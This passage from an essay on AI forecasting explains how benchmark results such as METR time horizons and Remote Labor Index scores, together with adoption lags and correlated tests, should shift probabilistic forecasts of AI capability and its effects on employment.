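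But Manifold's question was about December, and the score had passed 15% by July. A result that people expected can still be informative if it comes early. In the LEAP survey, METR's 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon that the Forecasting Research Institute gives as three hours and six minutes (Naam puts it at about four hours). At the experts' pace, the horizon would have reached the lower figure in early December. Reaching it in May was a good reason to assume a faster pace, though one noisy measurement shouldn't replace the old pace entirely.

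Long-range forecasts should usually move less. LEAP also asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Models improved greatly in those nine months, but people had expected much of that improvement, and it didn't determine how society would be using AI 14 years later.

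### Adding the adoption lag

A forecast of economic disruption also has to allow for the adoption lag. Suppose a forecaster expects the necessary capability to arrive at the start of 2029, with a standard deviation of two years, and adoption to take five more years, with a standard deviation of three. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the expected date of disruption is the start of 2034, with a standard deviation of √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6 years.

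Weak results then persuade her to expect the capability a year later.

| | Before the results | After the results |
|---|---|---|
| Average date of capability | 2029 | 2030 |
| Chance of capability before 2030 | 69% | 50% |
| Average date of disruption | 2034 | 2035 |
| Chance of disruption before 2032 | 29% | 20% |

The chance of capability falls by 19 percentage points and the chance of disruption by nine, though each falls by nearly 30% in proportion. The chance of disruption falls by fewer points because it was lower to begin with and because the date is more uncertain. The average date of disruption still moves by the full year, so the common description of the lag as absorbing the shock is only partly right.

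A forecaster should say whether she is changing a date or a probability, because "my date moved by a year" sounds far more dramatic than "my probability fell by nine points," even though both can describe the same update.

The independence assumption is doubtful because better AI might shorten the lag, in which case weaker agents would mean both later capability and slower adoption. But a delay in capability could also shorten the lag, because firms that spend the extra year cleaning up their data and deciding who may see it will have less to do when capable agents arrive.

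| Effect of a one-year delay in capability on the time adoption takes | Average date of disruption | Chance of disruption before 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Half a year shorter, because firms prepare in the meantime | Mid-2034 | 24% |
| No change | 2035 | 20% |
| One year longer, because weaker AI helps less with installation | 2036 | 13% |

If good results instead brought capability forward by a year and cut a year from adoption, the chance of disruption before 2032 would rise from 29% to 50%. Someone who thinks AI will speed up its own adoption should therefore adjust their forecast much more in response to capability results, good or bad.

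The lag also limits how far the Remote Labor Index scores should move a forecast of disruption. Suppose the forecaster gives disruption before 2032 a 50% chance under fast progress, 25% under medium progress and 10% under slow progress. Her overall probability of disruption starts at 28%. It drops to 25% after the October score and rises to 37% after the summer score, or to 31% if the scaffold explains part of the increase in the score. Between October and summer, her probability of fast progress rises by up to 31 points, but her probability of disruption rises by at most 12 points.

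Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, also seem to expect only a modest link between AI progress and total employment. On 5 December 2026, the median forecast in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* was that US employment in 2030 would be 0.94% below its 2025 level. If AI benchmarks stagnate, the median forecast was 0.86% above that level. For 2035, the two medians were 2.24% below and 0.69% above. Holding AI at roughly its 2026 level would therefore change the 2030 forecast by less than two percentage points. The uncertainty is much larger, as the middle half of the unconditional forecast runs from a fall of 6.2% to a rise of 3.2%.

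This comparison is rough because different people answered the two questions. Stagnating benchmarks also wouldn't stop AI from affecting jobs. In Metaculus' *What will the percent change in the US employment levels be*, forecasters say that a model as good as Claude Opus 4.6 could become cheap enough to run for hours, and that better elicitation would get more out of existing models. They also mention a possible economic crash, which would reduce employment for a different reason. Metaculus notes that official projections show employment growing by about 3% over the next decade, so forecasters who expect growth of 0.69% by 2035 already think something will hold it back, even without further progress in AI.

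Economists are more uncertain about the effects of capable AI than about its arrival. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* (2026) lists their median forecasts for the share of American adults in the labour force in 2050: 59.2% in the slow scenario, 57.0% in the moderate one and 55.0% in the rapid one. Weighting these by the economists' original probabilities gives 57.6%. If the summer score raises the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 38%, the weighted figure falls by about one percentage point, to 56.4%. That change is small compared with the range the economists considered plausible in the rapid scenario alone, which is 45.5% to 61%.

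Karger and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they separated the sources of disagreement among experts. The experts disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about the pace of AI progress. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite. If Karger and colleagues are right, another benchmark score can't resolve most of the dispute, and better evidence about how firms respond to capable AI would help more.

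### Which evidence deserves weight for which target

The next table rates common kinds of evidence for the four targets. The ratings are judgments, and they assume a study of recent models.

| Evidence | Test capability | Unaided work | Adoption | Economic change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically graded tasks, such as METR's | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Weak | Real work is messier and harder to check |
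| Complete projects with human graders, such as the RLI | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Weak | The client has already written the brief |
| Simulated businesses | Moderate | Weak | Weak | Weak | Results vary widely between simulators |
| Records of unaided success at work | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | Weak | The requests are real, but employees choose what to delegate |
| Randomised trials with employees | Weak | Weak | Moderate | Moderate | They measure the benefit of AI with human help |
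| Surveys of firms and data on AI spending | Weak | Weak | Strong | Moderate | They measure use, not the quality of the work |
| Employment and productivity statistics | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong | They measure the outcome, but late |

Evidence generally deserves the most weight when it measures what is being forecast. A record of how often agents complete real requests without help almost directly measures unaided work, so a ten-point change in that record might matter more than a 50-point change on a benchmark. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho goes further and calls it fundamentally flawed to predict job automation from benchmarks such as GDPval. That criticism is reasonable for forecasts of employment but too strong for forecasts of test capability, which benchmarks measure directly.

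A measure is also more useful if we know what value it would reach when the forecast event happens. Lifland and colleagues give coding uplift more weight than revenue or the time horizon in their forecast of an automated coder, because they find it clearer how large the uplift would have to be. The RLI is less useful for forecasting employment because nobody knows whether a 30% fall in customer service jobs corresponds to an automation rate of 50%, 80% or 99%, or to any particular rate.

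How much each kind of evidence should count also depends on how far off the forecast date is. Employment statistics lag, so for a date as far off as 2032, evidence about unaided work and adoption should count for more than the table suggests. For a question about next year, the statistics should count most, because little that happens in a laboratory now could show up in national employment by then.

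### Common errors

**Counting similar benchmarks as independent.** A strong new model usually improves on many tests at once. Suppose it does well on five, and each result is twice as likely under fast progress as under slow. Multiplying the ratios gives 32, which would take even odds to 97%. But if all five tests measure the same underlying ability, they are worth little more than one. When *n* equally informative scores have a correlation of *r* with one another under each hypothesis, they are worth about

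n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent scores. With five tests and a correlation of 0.8, that is 1.2 scores, and the combined ratio is about 2.3 instead of 32. High correlations are plausible. Epoch AI found that scores on computer use and very hard maths were closely related to scores on coding and machine learning, perhaps because one general ability lies behind them all. A result from a different kind of evidence, such as a record of work inside a firm, adds much more than a sixth benchmark.

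**Using results from superseded models.** People still cite the RLI's 2.5% to describe what AI can do. In December 2026, that figure is useful only as a starting point for measuring improvement, and a forecaster who has already counted the improvement shouldn't also lower the forecast because the first score was low. Similarly, if a paper published today reports that a model from early 2025 failed at long tasks, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, because every current hypothesis about AI already accounts for that failure.

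A forecaster should write down her likelihoods before she sees a result, because afterwards it's easy to believe that her favoured hypothesis predicted it. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says the organisation's staff found it useful to record their predictions for 2025 in advance and compare them with events. For each hypothesis, the likelihoods should cover every possible result and add up to 100%. This stops her from treating every outcome as what fast progress would have produced.

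The next table shows the same calculation for the best RLI score at the end of 2027, starting from probabilities of 38% for fast, 42% for medium and 20% for slow. The likelihoods are again illustrative.

| Best score at the end of 2027 | Likelihood: fast / medium / slow | Overall chance | Forecast afterwards: fast / medium / slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | 5% / 20% / 55% | 21% | 9% / 39% / 52% |
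| 50% to 70% | 20% / 45% / 35% | 34% | 23% / 56% / 21% |
| Above 70% | 75% / 35% / 10% | 45% | 63% / 33% / 4% |

A score of 60% would be well above any score published so far, yet it should lower this forecaster's probability of fast progress from 38% to 23%, because she expected an even higher score if progress was fast. Without the table, she would probably have taken the improvement as evidence of fast progress.

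An enthusiast can blame low scores on poor elicitation, and a sceptic can attribute high scores to a better scaffold or training to the test. Any of these explanations may be true, but it is a mistake to apply them only to unwelcome results. If both start at 30% for fast progress, an enthusiast who dismisses the October score and counts the summer one in full ends at 61%, while a sceptic who does the reverse ends at 21%. Each could have predicted the direction of the change before seeing any scores, which breaks the rule that the expected change must be zero.

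An explanation should change the likelihoods as much as the evidence for it supports. If nobody has tested the explanation, the forecaster can give it a probability and use that to average the likelihoods with and without it, as in the example above. She should apply the same standard when the next result supports her forecast.
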